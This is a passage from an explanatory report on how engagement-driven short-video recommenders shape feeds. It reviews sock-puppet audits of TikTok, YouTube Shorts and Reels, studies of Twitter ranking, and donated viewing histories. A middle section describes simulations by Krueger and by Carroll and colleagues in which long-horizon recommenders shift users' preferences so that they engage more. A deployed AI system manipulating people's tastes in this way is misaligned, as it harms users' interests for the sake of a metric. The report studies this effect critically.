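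Arousal might also do harm in itself. In the original example, if each unit of arousal reduces a video's value to the viewer by more than a quarter of a unit, the winning video leaves her worse off than a random one would. It is uncertain whether hostile content does this kind of harm. In their survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, but profanity made no significant difference.

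A later experiment found that hiding toxic posts made people feel worse. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. When a browser extension hid toxic posts, users' scores on an index of anxiety and depression symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect. Users who had toxic posts hidden from them also became lonelier, perhaps because those posts included arguments among people they knew.

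This makes it hard to assume that hostile posts always harm the people who read them, although it isn't evidence about harm to the people the posts attack. The effect was stronger for people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. The finding may therefore not apply to short-video feeds, which consist largely of clips from strangers.

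### How a feed narrows

Each video the recommender shows affects its later choices, because it learns from the viewer's reactions to the videos it has shown.

Suppose a viewer finishes 60% of sad clips and 50% of all others, and sad clips start out as 10% of her feed. After each batch, the system multiplies the share of each kind by its finish rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The ratio of sad clips to others grows by a fifth each time. After 12 batches, sad clips make up half of the feed, and after 24 they make up about 90%. Her taste has not changed, but the repeated multiplication has turned a slight preference for sad clips into a feed made up mostly of them.

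No platform is known to use exactly this rule, and TikTok works against it by replacing similar neighbouring videos. The next section describes tests with artificial accounts that measure how far real feeds narrow.

A narrowing feed will also become more extreme if more intense clips hold the viewer's attention slightly better. If she finishes a few more of the moderate sad clips than the mild ones, and a few more again of the severe ones, the same feedback moves her feed towards the severe clips. If she tends to swipe away from severe clips, her feed settles on milder ones instead. Feedback therefore magnifies any advantage extreme clips already have with a particular viewer, but doesn't create one.

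The same sort of loop can change who uses a platform. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. The recommender's results improve even if nobody has changed their mind, because the people who disliked the articles have left.

### Changing what viewers want

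Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases like this, in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives. A recommender can get better at predicting clicks by learning more about its users, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, because some users leave or the interests of those who stay change. Such shifts aren't always bad. An effective collision warning changes its own data by preventing crashes.

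When a recommendation system is rewarded for total engagement over months, training can reinforce choices that change a user's tastes in ways that increase later viewing. Training only on the response to the next video gives no reward for that later viewing. This can happen with long-term rewards even if no engineer intends it and the system has no concept of manipulation.

Keeping a system short-sighted is harder than it sounds. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a program repeatedly played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but gained it a full point in the next round. A program rewarded only for the current round should learn not to cooperate, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. In large groups, the programs often learned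 to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed.

The researchers also built a simulated news recommender. They assumed that showing someone an article increases their interest in its topic, and that people return more often when the top article interests them more. The audience usually ended up with only one type of user. Adding the copy-the-best procedure made the audience change faster and people's interests shift faster and further. Because the researchers had built both kinds of shift into the simulation, it shows that a training method can increase them, but not that real viewers behave this way.

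The result may still matter for real platforms. Kuaishou's engineers compare new models partly by how many users return over seven days, and choosing models this way could favour long-term effects that the models' training does not account for. But this is an analogy, and Krueger and colleagues did not test a live platform.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated how recommenders affect individual tastes. Their artificial users gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect the recommender to offer. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over the whole run achieved more engagement than a short-sighted one (7.49 compared with 5.71). But when the researchers scored users' choices by their original tastes, the short-sighted recommender got 1.99 and the long-horizon one got −0.08, which means that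 users of the long-horizon recommender were choosing items they would originally have considered worthless.

The short-sighted recommender also moved people's tastes in the same direction, but not as far, so training for the short term reduces the problem without removing it.

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that a long-horizon system could gain by shifting users' tastes. Users with certain tastes made less random choices, which made them easier to engage. In 2022 the researchers wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Neither simulation shows that extreme tastes produce more engagement. That could happen if people with strong preferences engage more than people with mild ones, a possibility Carroll and colleagues mention, but a strong preference for football would have the same effect.

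A platform that uses reinforcement learning, the training method behind Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon recommender, isn't necessarily optimising for the long term. Kuaishou's OneRec also uses it, but its P-Score reward is based on predicted reactions to the candidate videos, not on what a viewer will want in six months.

### What pulls the other way

Boredom limits how far a feed can narrow. In the example of the sad clips, suppose the viewer's finish rate for them falls as they fill more of her feed, reaching 50% when they make up 30% of it. They then have no advantage over other clips, so their share stops growing. In the document that leaked in 2021, TikTok's engineers worried about boredom, so the company had a commercial reason to limit repetition before regulators demanded it.

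Platforms also lose money when users quit, and the larger ones track retention. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement rises until the viewer leaves, so a short trial could miss the risk that users will quit. Departures can also mislead a company in the way Krueger and colleagues describe, because those who remain are the ones who like what the feed has become.

Advertisers often object to appearing next to hateful material, but this may put little pressure on platforms to remove it. Many raised concerns after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. The price of a thousand ad views there fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024, according to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who treat this as anecdotal evidence. In their experiment, hiding toxic posts cut the number of ads people saw on Facebook by 27%. A platform that hid such posts for everyone would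 need advertisers to pay more per view to make up for the lost views.

Harmless entertainment probably does the most to limit the promotion of extreme content. Jokes, songs, goals and animal rescues are also arousing, and there are a great many of them. Suppose that 2% of the candidate videos are hostile, that their engagement averages half a standard deviation higher than that of the rest, and that engagement in both groups is normally distributed with the same spread. If the system shows the top 10% of videos by engagement, about 4% of those will be hostile. If it shows only the top 0.1%, about 9% will be. That is more than four times their share of the candidates, although about nine in ten of the videos shown are still harmless. If hostile videos were instead half a standard deviation less engaging than the rest, they would make up only about 0.3% of that top 0.1%.

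### When the argument holds

Maximising watch time favours extreme content only if extreme clips can hold a particular viewer's attention as well as the best harmless alternatives, not just average ones. Enough extreme clips must also pass the safety check, and the ranking formula must not subtract points for them. Finally, any boredom, regret or quitting they cause must either come too late for the platform to measure or reduce watch time by less than the clips add.

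Promoting extreme clips because they hold attention makes viewers worse off only if viewers watch on impulses they would reject on reflection, or if the clips harm them in some other way. The stronger claim that feeds change what people want requires both that recommendations can shift tastes and that the system gains from shifting them. So far, the case for this stronger claim rests mainly on simulations.

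Extreme videos hold some viewers' attention but not others', so average watch time is a poor guide to what a personalised feed will promote. Suppose one person in 50 lingers on self-harm videos while the other 49 immediately swipe past them. The videos' average watch time would be very low, and a feed that showed everyone the same popular clips would drop them. A personalised feed would stop showing them to the 49 and show more of them to the one who lingers.

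## What do test accounts find on TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Reels?

Researchers can test from outside the platform whether a feed gives more self-harm videos to the one viewer in 50 who lingers on them. They create an account, linger on such videos and record what the app shows next. This is called a sock-puppet audit, after the slang term for a fake online identity. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) lists it as one of five ways to audit a recommender. The other four are reading the platform's code, questioning its users, collecting its pages in bulk and recruiting volunteers to do the testing.

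### How researchers build an audit

An audit starts with a new account, on a phone or in a web browser. The researchers choose its stated age and gender, and route its traffic through a server in the country they want to study. Many then seed the account by having it watch videos on one theme, found through search or taken from selected channels. Some check that the seeding worked. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, then checked about 60 recommendations per account for signs of that leaning.

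Next, the account scrolls through the feed following scripted rules, such as watching every video on its theme to the end and skipping the rest. In several recent audits, researchers use a language model to select the rule for each video as it appears, based on its caption or transcript. Finally, people or software label the recorded videos, and the researchers compare the results with those of an account that differs in only one respect.

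Test accounts let researchers control viewing behaviour. If two accounts differ only in what they watch, any difference between their feeds comes from that or from chance. But the researchers invent this behaviour, so it may not match how real people use the platforms.

### How quickly a feed learns an interest

For *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran 42 bots between June and August 2024. Each was programmed to favour videos about gaming, food or both. When a video matched its topics, the bot liked it, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. It skipped other videos after watching 5–10% of each. Most bots watched about 3,000 videos in a week.

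TikTok usually began showing bots more videos about their chosen interest within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. The increase came after 66 videos on average for gaming and 140 for food. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming bots and 52% for food bots.

TikTok removed the bots meant to provide a neutral comparison feed, so Baumann and colleagues compared each group partly with bots that had the other interest. In one gaming run, food videos made up 2.7% of the feed, and a typical food bot saw about 19 times that share. But gaming videos filled more than half of that feed, which left less room for food. Food made up 5.8% of the non-gaming videos, and using that figure lowers the ratio to about nine, which is still a large effect.

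Even where amplification was strongest, about a third of the videos in the feed had nothing to do with the bot's interest. Once the gaming feeds had adapted, the next video was about gaming 68% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after an unrelated one. The mixture therefore looks steady rather than increasingly narrow, but the calculation assumes that it had settled, so it can't rule out slow further narrowing.

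These bots gave much stronger signals than most people do, but weaker signals can also change a feed. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, had some bots signal interest only by watching videos with certain popular hashtags for longer than other videos. The share of such videos in their feeds rose steadily, and it rose most when the bots watched each one four times.

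Gaming and food are harmless, popular subjects. TikTok might detect an interest in self-harm just as quickly, but it has rules and filters for self-harm content that it doesn't need for recipes. Measuring their effect requires tests on sensitive material.

### Partisan feeds before the 2024 US election

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), covered 323 test runs and more than 280,000 recommended videos. Each week for 27 weeks, the team set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

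Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favourable to the other side, most of it attacks on Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own account of the project, reports that Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party 14.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts.

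An engagement-driven system could produce this skew without any political aim if Republican videos drew more reactions. The researchers built 48 statistical models to estimate how much skew to expect from likes, comments, shares and follower counts. The actual skew was substantially larger in every case.

Popularity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole skew, but this doesn't rule out engagement optimisation. The models used public totals, not TikTok's predictions about each viewer. If people tend to watch attacks on Democrats to the end without pressing "like", the recommender could favour those videos for a reason that doesn't show up in public counts. The researchers say they can't tell whether the skew came from deliberate design, from the system's response to the available videos, or from both.

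The Republican seed channels belonged more often to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders, so TikTok may have been responding to the style of the videos as well as their politics. In a preprint of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues explain that they could classify only the 22.8% of unique recommended videos that had English transcripts. They found no significant difference in partisan mix between these and a large sample of the others.

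Both groups saw more attack videos than supportive ones. This result concerns hostility as well as partisanship, but it shows that TikTok amplified attacks only if they made up a smaller share of the videos it could have recommended than of those it did.

### Feeds that dilute a contested topic

Other audits found that contested material became less common in the feed over time. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 accounts that appeared to be in the United States. They studied four polarising topics, with accounts on both sides of each, and used cooking as a neutral comparison. A language model chose the videos that matched each account's interests, and the account watched each one in full, liked it and bookmarked it.

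The researchers seeded each of 32 accounts with both cooking and a polarising topic. Cooking videos came to dominate these accounts' feeds, and the polarising topics almost disappeared. Another 32 accounts were seeded with a polarising topic alone, but still responded to any cooking videos they were shown. Eight accounts covered each topic, for up to about an hour a day over 15 days.

| Topic | Videos on the topic, all eight accounts | Average per account per day |
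|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 |
| Vaccines | 126 | 1 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 |
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 |

Accounts seeded with anti-vaccine videos saw an average of only two vaccine videos over the whole period. Flat-earth accounts saw a growing number of flat-earth videos at first, mostly in support of the theory, but after five days cooking videos began to dominate. On political accounts, by contrast, political videos soon made up 60–80% of the feed, and their share stayed high apart from two short dips. Most of these videos agreed with the side the account had been trained on.

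The leading hashtags for vaccines and politics both had tens of millions of uses, so the supply of videos doesn't seem to explain the contrast between the two topics. TikTok may limit topics that attract misinformation, but an outside test can't confirm that. The script also favoured cooking, because the account liked and bookmarked every recipe but had little chance to show interest in vaccines when few vaccine videos appeared. A viewer who cared only about vaccines might have had a different feed.

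Recommendations on YouTube Shorts also shifted from politics to entertainment. For *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) collected 685,842 videos by opening starting videos and scrolling through the next 50 recommendations after each. Some starting videos were about the South China Sea dispute or Taiwan's 2024 election. Relevance to the starting topic fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, whether the program watched each video for 3, 15 or up to 60 seconds. Joyful videos became more common and angry ones rarer. A smaller study of images from 11,000 Shorts, *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025), also found that recommendations strayed further from South China Sea videos than from general ones.

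These results describe what YouTube shows new viewers, because each session began in a fresh browser with no login, cookies or viewing history. The program also didn't favour political videos as it scrolled. The tests are evidence against the idea that one political Short sends any viewer towards extremism, but they don't show what happens to someone who returns every day and keeps choosing angry videos.

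### What accounts posing as teenagers see

For *Recommending Toxicity* (Baker, Ging and Andreasen, 2024), researchers at Dublin City University tested logged-in accounts that kept watching videos. They set up ten blank phones, five for TikTok and five for YouTube Shorts. On each platform, they used two accounts to pose as boys aged 16 and 18 who liked sport, gyms and video games. They used two more to seek out the "manosphere", a loose network of male-supremacist and anti-feminist influencers such as Andrew Tate. The fifth was a control, on which they sought out nothing in particular.

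The researchers coded 29 hours of video by hand. Toxic content averaged 61.5% of recommendations on Shorts and 34.7% on TikTok. Shorts recommended more of this content to accounts that looked for manosphere videos than to accounts with ordinary interests (71.4% compared with 51.6%), while TikTok recommended slightly less (32.5% compared with 36.6%). Once an account watched manosphere videos, the number recommended to it rose rapidly. By the last round, after about 400 videos, toxic content made up 76% of recommendations on TikTok and 78% on Shorts.

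The ordinary accounts provide the more worrying result, because the researchers had not used them to seek out this material. But Baker and colleagues counted as "toxic" everything they had coded except generic videos featuring known influencers. Common themes included self-discipline and getting rich through hard work, as well as claims that women routinely make false rape accusations. The study also used only one phone for each combination of age, interest and platform, so the differences between types of account could be partly due to chance.

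Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, separated the effect of what a user searches for from the effect of what they watch afterwards. Their 30 TikTok accounts, which didn't pose specifically as teenagers, began with searches such as "I feel depressed and lonely" or "depression help". For a week, some lingered on mental-health videos, some skipped them, and some watched every video for about the same time. For the accounts that lingered, mental-health videos eventually made up about 18 of the 40 videos they saw each day (45%). The share was 11–13% for those that skipped them and 16–20% for those that watched all videos equally.

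The wording of the search mattered less than watching, but it changed the balance of supportive and potentially harmful videos. Among accounts that lingered on videos, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful ones. Every group saw some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide or self-harm.

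Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on what TikTok shows, even when the user avoids the subject afterwards. Their design doesn't establish this, because every account made a search, and TikTok might show a fair number of mental-health videos to any new American account. The comparison between accounts that lingered and accounts that skipped is much stronger, because they started in the same way.

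Amnesty International's tests in 2023 and 2025 documented self-harm and suicidal content reaching new teenage accounts within hours, according to *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026). For a 13-year-old's account, that is evidence that safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure amplification, because even random selection could show such videos that quickly. If one eligible video in 100 dealt with suicide, someone watching randomly selected videos for 20 seconds each would see one in about half an hour on average.

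Audits disagree about whether TikTok protects younger users better than adults. According to Saffari and Pierri, *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) compared ten Italian accounts aged 13 with ten aged just over 18 and found that TikTok's safeguards made no meaningful difference. They also report that *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, 2025) found that 13-year-olds met harmful content more often than 18-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Saffari and Pierri's own results were closer to protection in Sweden and Italy. When their accounts only scrolled, the estimated share of harmful content rose from 24% at age 13 to 38% at age 19 in Sweden and from 28% to 49% in Italy, but was about 23% at every age in France.

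Researchers have tested Reels much less than TikTok. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2026), one study that includes Reels, analyses 4,492 short videos that TikTok, Reels and Shorts recommended to test profiles in spring 2023. The profiles were set up as eight-year-olds or 16-year-olds, including some 16-year-olds who were struggling with their mental health. On average, 16% of the people rating a video considered it problematic for children and 17% considered it mentally distressing.

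Problematic videos got no more or less engagement than others, and distressing ones got fewer views and likes. This is evidence against the idea that disturbing videos are generally more popular, but it is weak evidence about personalised ranking, because Xue and colleagues had only public totals. Their categories were also broad, and the largest group of distressing videos included frightening animals, such as a hatching python.

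### Why the results conflict

Differences in how the test accounts were scripted could by themselves produce very different feeds. Saffari and Pierri's accounts waited no more than a second between scrolls, so they gave TikTok almost no sign of liking anything. When these accounts searched for harmful keywords, 35–56% of the results were harmful, but their feeds returned to normal afterwards. Jamie and colleagues' accounts watched 14 videos from their searches for 10–15 seconds each, and the feeds of those that kept lingering on videos changed drastically.

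Results also varied by country. Italian accounts saw the most harmful content at every age when they only scrolled, although TikTok had about four times as many moderators for Italian as for Swedish. Rules can also be applied unevenly across languages. In the Italian test of 20 accounts, TikTok sometimes blocked youth accounts from searching for "alcohol" in English but returned results for the Italian "Alcol".

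Results may also depend on when the test was run. Between April and November 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues found a skew towards Republican content on TikTok. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues trained four accounts equally on both sides of US politics, and their feeds leaned strongly to the left. TikTok's system or the news may have changed between the two studies. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States and the popularity of recent videos could account for part of the lean.

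Mosnar and colleagues tested how well such findings last by repeating earlier TikTok audits about three and a half years after the first of them. The work took roughly nine person-months, partly because earlier teams had published incomplete code or no code that still worked. Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but in the repeat, watching videos had the strongest influence.

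TikTok's recommender may have changed, but the way the audits were run could also explain the results. Mosnar and colleagues requested the data that TikTok held on their bots and found that most of the likes and follows the bots had made on the website were missing. The recommender may never have received them. In one of the older audits, bots also watched videos on their supposed interest for less time than other videos. Kaplan and colleagues avoid the first problem by testing the mobile app, which most earlier audits did not use because it is harder to automate.

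The findings depended on how similarity between feeds was measured. By a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds in different countries had about a tenth as much in common as feeds within the United States. By a looser measure, feeds in different countries had about 65% in common, compared with 80–90% for feeds within the United States.

Labelling adds uncertainty too. Saffari and Pierri's best software agreed only moderately with native speakers, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting for its known errors raised their overall estimate for French accounts set up as 40-year-olds from no more than 32% to about 49%. Sexually suggestive videos were the largest category of harm in every group, so a team that left them out would report much lower figures from the same feeds.

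### How many observations does an audit really have?

Audits often report large numbers of videos, but the videos shown to one account aren't independent, because TikTok chooses each one partly based on what that account watched before. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show how badly treating videos as independent can mislead. Instead of using sock puppets, they recorded hourly public view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts to test the claim that TikTok secretly limits the reach of one side (shadow banning).

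On the Israel–Palestine topic, views per follower differed between the two sides with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ when every hourly count was treated as a separate observation. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large if the observations really were independent. When each account was reduced to a single value, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.81).

The mistake is called pseudoreplication. A video's view count at three o'clock is nearly the same as at two o'clock, so the second reading adds hardly any information. Statisticians estimate the loss with a quantity called the design effect:

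design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of readings per video and ρ is the correlation between readings of the same video. With about 184 readings per video and a correlation of 0.98, the design effect is about 180. The 173,050 hourly readings on the chosen topics therefore carried about as much information as 960 independent ones. Those videos came from only a few dozen accounts, which reduces the effective sample size further. When Ibrahim and Girmay shuffled the political labels at random, so that no true difference could exist, pooling the readings still produced an apparent difference 95% of the time.

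The same arithmetic applies to test accounts, because videos in the same feed tend to be similar. Suppose five bots watch 280 videos each, and the correlation between videos in the same feed is only 0.1. The design effect is about 29, so the 1,400 videos give about as much information as 48 independent ones. This is a serious problem for small audits, because feeds vary a lot by chance. In Mosnar and colleagues' tests, two accounts with identical behaviour had an average hashtag similarity of only about 10%. The *Nature* study is less affected, since it used hundreds of accounts and allowed for the similarity of videos within each bot's feed and within each week.

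With so few accounts, Ibrahim and Girmay could rule out large differences in reach but not small ones. Public view counts also don't show whether a video got few views because the platform chose to hide it or because viewers weren't interested.

### The platforms' objections

Platforms commonly object that bots don't behave like people. A real teenager might watch football, a song and a friend's joke between two sad videos, and be bored by a third. Researchers largely accept this. Baumann and colleagues say their bots come nowhere near replicating real behaviour, and Pecher and colleagues warn that TikTok may treat new accounts differently from established ones.

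The objection that test accounts behave artificially is strong against headline percentages. A figure such as 76% toxic content describes what appeared on a phone that researchers used in a particular way for two or three hours, not what a typical 16-year-old sees. The objection is weaker against comparisons between accounts that differ only in what they watch, because artificial behaviour they share can't explain why they are shown different videos. It does little to excuse a platform that shows suicide videos to an account registered to a 13-year-old, since those videos are unsuitable whatever the child's other interests.

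Platforms make outside testing less reliable when they remove fake accounts, though they can reasonably say they have to, because propagandists use them too. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' bots during their study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned bots so quickly that the team couldn't run the test. The accounts that survive may not be typical of those researchers set out to test.

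### More of the same, or more extreme?

Several teams have found good evidence that feeds narrow. Their tests cover subjects from gaming to depression and include comparisons between accounts that differed only in what they watched. The narrowing usually levels off, and for some topics it never happens.

Escalation is harder to test. Researchers would need to grade videos by severity, have an account respond in the same way to every grade, and check whether the average grade rises over time. A growing share of depression videos doesn't show escalation, because the later videos might be no darker than the earlier ones. None of the main audits described here measures severity this way.

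The Dublin study comes closest to showing escalation, because accounts that began with ordinary interests (gyms and gaming) received male-supremacist videos. But the researchers counted toxic videos without measuring whether they became more hateful. Many young men who watch gym videos may also watch Andrew Tate. If so, a recommender that matches people with similar viewing histories would link the two subjects without giving extra weight to more extreme material.

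Pecher and colleagues tracked whether political feeds moved towards one side. Accounts trained on a single side kept getting mostly that side, with no further drift. This shows reinforcement, but it doesn't rule out a feed becoming far more hostile while staying on the same side. On YouTube Shorts, Cakmak and colleagues found that recommendations moved away from anger and towards entertainment, though only for viewers without a history.

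Even with better grading, bots could miss some escalation. If feeds escalate because some people watch slightly more intense videos for slightly longer, a bot that treats every video on its theme alike will never trigger it. Researchers could program a bot to prefer more intense videos, but they would need records from real users to find out how many viewers have that preference.

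## How much is the algorithm's doing and how much the viewer's?

A test account has no tastes of its own, so it can't show what a real person would have watched under a different system. Someone with a feed full of angry political clips might have looked for them anyway, or might have preferred never to see them. Researchers have tried several ways to find out which, and their results bear on three separate questions: whether the feed shows people more extreme material than a comparison feed would, whether people seek that material out, and whether seeing it changes them. The answer to one can be yes even when the answer to the other two is no.

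### Two feeds for the same person

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of each participant's Twitter feed, collected at the same moment. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

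The chronological feed reflects each person's own choice of accounts, so a difference between it and the ranked feed suggests an effect of the ranking. Milli and colleagues measured differences in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to their authors' political opponents, both by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

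| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The bottom row weakens the defence that engagement reveals what people want. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Yet participants only slightly preferred the tweets it chose, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. So the ranking was not just showing people the political tweets they would have chosen themselves.

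Milli and colleagues also tested a feed made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-ranked one. But nearly all of the reduction came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Giving people the tweets they ask for may therefore mean they hear less from those they disagree with.

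That side effect may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. About half of them came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose from. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets that readers wanted equally, the feed became much less hostile without leaning further towards the reader's own side.

People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them, so the chronological feed also reflects some of the algorithm's influence, and comparing the two feeds misses that part. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

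### Replies to posts that people dislike

A later study suggests one way that engagement and preference differ. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 Americans who used X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model then judged which of these values each post in their feeds expressed.

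For each person, the researchers compared two orderings of the 19 values, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The values in posts from accounts people followed matched their own moderately well, at 0.30. The values that X's ranking amplified had a slight negative correlation with their own, at −0.15. To explain the difference, Epstein and colleagues looked at what people did with posts during the following day.

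| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People repost and like what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with posts she objects to may therefore cause the system to show her more of them.

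This explanation is plausible but unproved. Epstein and colleagues didn't test it causally, and the weight comes from code that was more than a year old when they collected the feeds. Their engagement data for this step covered 961 actions by 149 people, so a share of 6.8% would be about 65 replies. The partisan gap is better supported because it reappeared in a second, preregistered study, although there the ranking matched Republicans' values very slightly (0.04) instead of conflicting with them.

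The researchers measured values rather than anger, although press coverage described the finding as X promoting "ragebait". The ranking favoured posts about following rules, keeping society secure and upholding tradition, and it demoted posts about caring for others. A post can offend a reader's values without being extreme.

X made no formal response, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied on 18 August 2026, the day after the study appeared. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that the finding was "no longer true". Bier said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. In July it had therefore multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts from friends, which pushes strangers' posts down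 by comparison. Bier said this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer still saw plenty of it, and neither one person's feed nor an executive's unsupported figure can establish how far it fell. But Bier's account supports the mechanism that Epstein and colleagues proposed, and he had seen the system from inside.

### What carries over to video

Both studies concern feeds made up largely of text, and neither measured how TikTok, Shorts or Reels rank clips, so their effect sizes can't be applied to short video. Both also use a chronological feed of followed accounts as the baseline, which isn't a useful comparison for the many TikTok users who follow hardly anyone.

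The lesson about weights does apply to TikTok, because an angry comment can raise a clip's score there just as an angry reply can raise a post's score on X.

Short-video platforms also rely much more on watching, which takes less deliberate thought than writing a reply. Milli and colleagues cite theories that algorithms trained on quick or passive behaviour pick up more of people's automatic biases. If those theories are right, what people engage with and what they prefer on reflection should differ more on TikTok than on Twitter, but testing this would require repeating the Twitter survey with short videos. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people on YouTube's main site mostly pick the next video themselves unless autoplay is on. Short-video viewers have less chance to correct the system through such choices.

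### Donated TikTok histories

European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and for TikTok users this includes every video they have watched. Zannettou and colleagues relied on this right for *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), the first study of its kind, in which 347 users donated histories covering 9.2 million views. Unlike a bot's log, these histories record what real people watched, skipped and liked.

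Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used these histories to estimate how much of a feed follows a user's known interests. They counted a video as personalised if it had a link to the user's earlier behaviour, such as sharing a hashtag with a recent video the user had liked. They counted everything else as exploration, in which the system tries something new. Of a user's first thousand videos (about three and a half days of viewing at 290 a day), between 30% and 50% were personalised in this sense.

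By this measure, at least half of a new user's feed had no visible link to what they had done before. But the estimate relies on hashtags, which unrelated videos can share, and TikTok can personalise a feed using similarities that hashtags don't record. Vombatkere and colleagues also found that likes and follows influenced personalisation most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues, in later tests with bots, found that watching videos had the most influence.

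The Washington Post used a larger collection to measure how easily people can get a subject out of their feeds. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'* (2025) republished the analysis, which covered nearly 900 American users and 14.8 million videos. For each mental-health video, the Post counted how many others the user had received in the previous 50 videos and in the next 50. It then averaged the change separately for videos that users watched almost to the end and those they skipped. It took 2.2 skips to undo the effect of one full view for mental health, compared with 1.3 for cats or politics.

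Amy Russell, one of the donors, first learned from TikTok that she might have ADHD, and a doctor later confirmed it. She is grateful, but about one in 11 of the videos it showed her still concerned mental health, and scrolling past them didn't seem to reduce their number. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that a subject may persist in a feed if people want it only some of the time. Someone who watches three mental health videos to the end on a bad evening and skips them for the rest of the week gives the system mixed evidence, and a full view seems to count for more than a skip.

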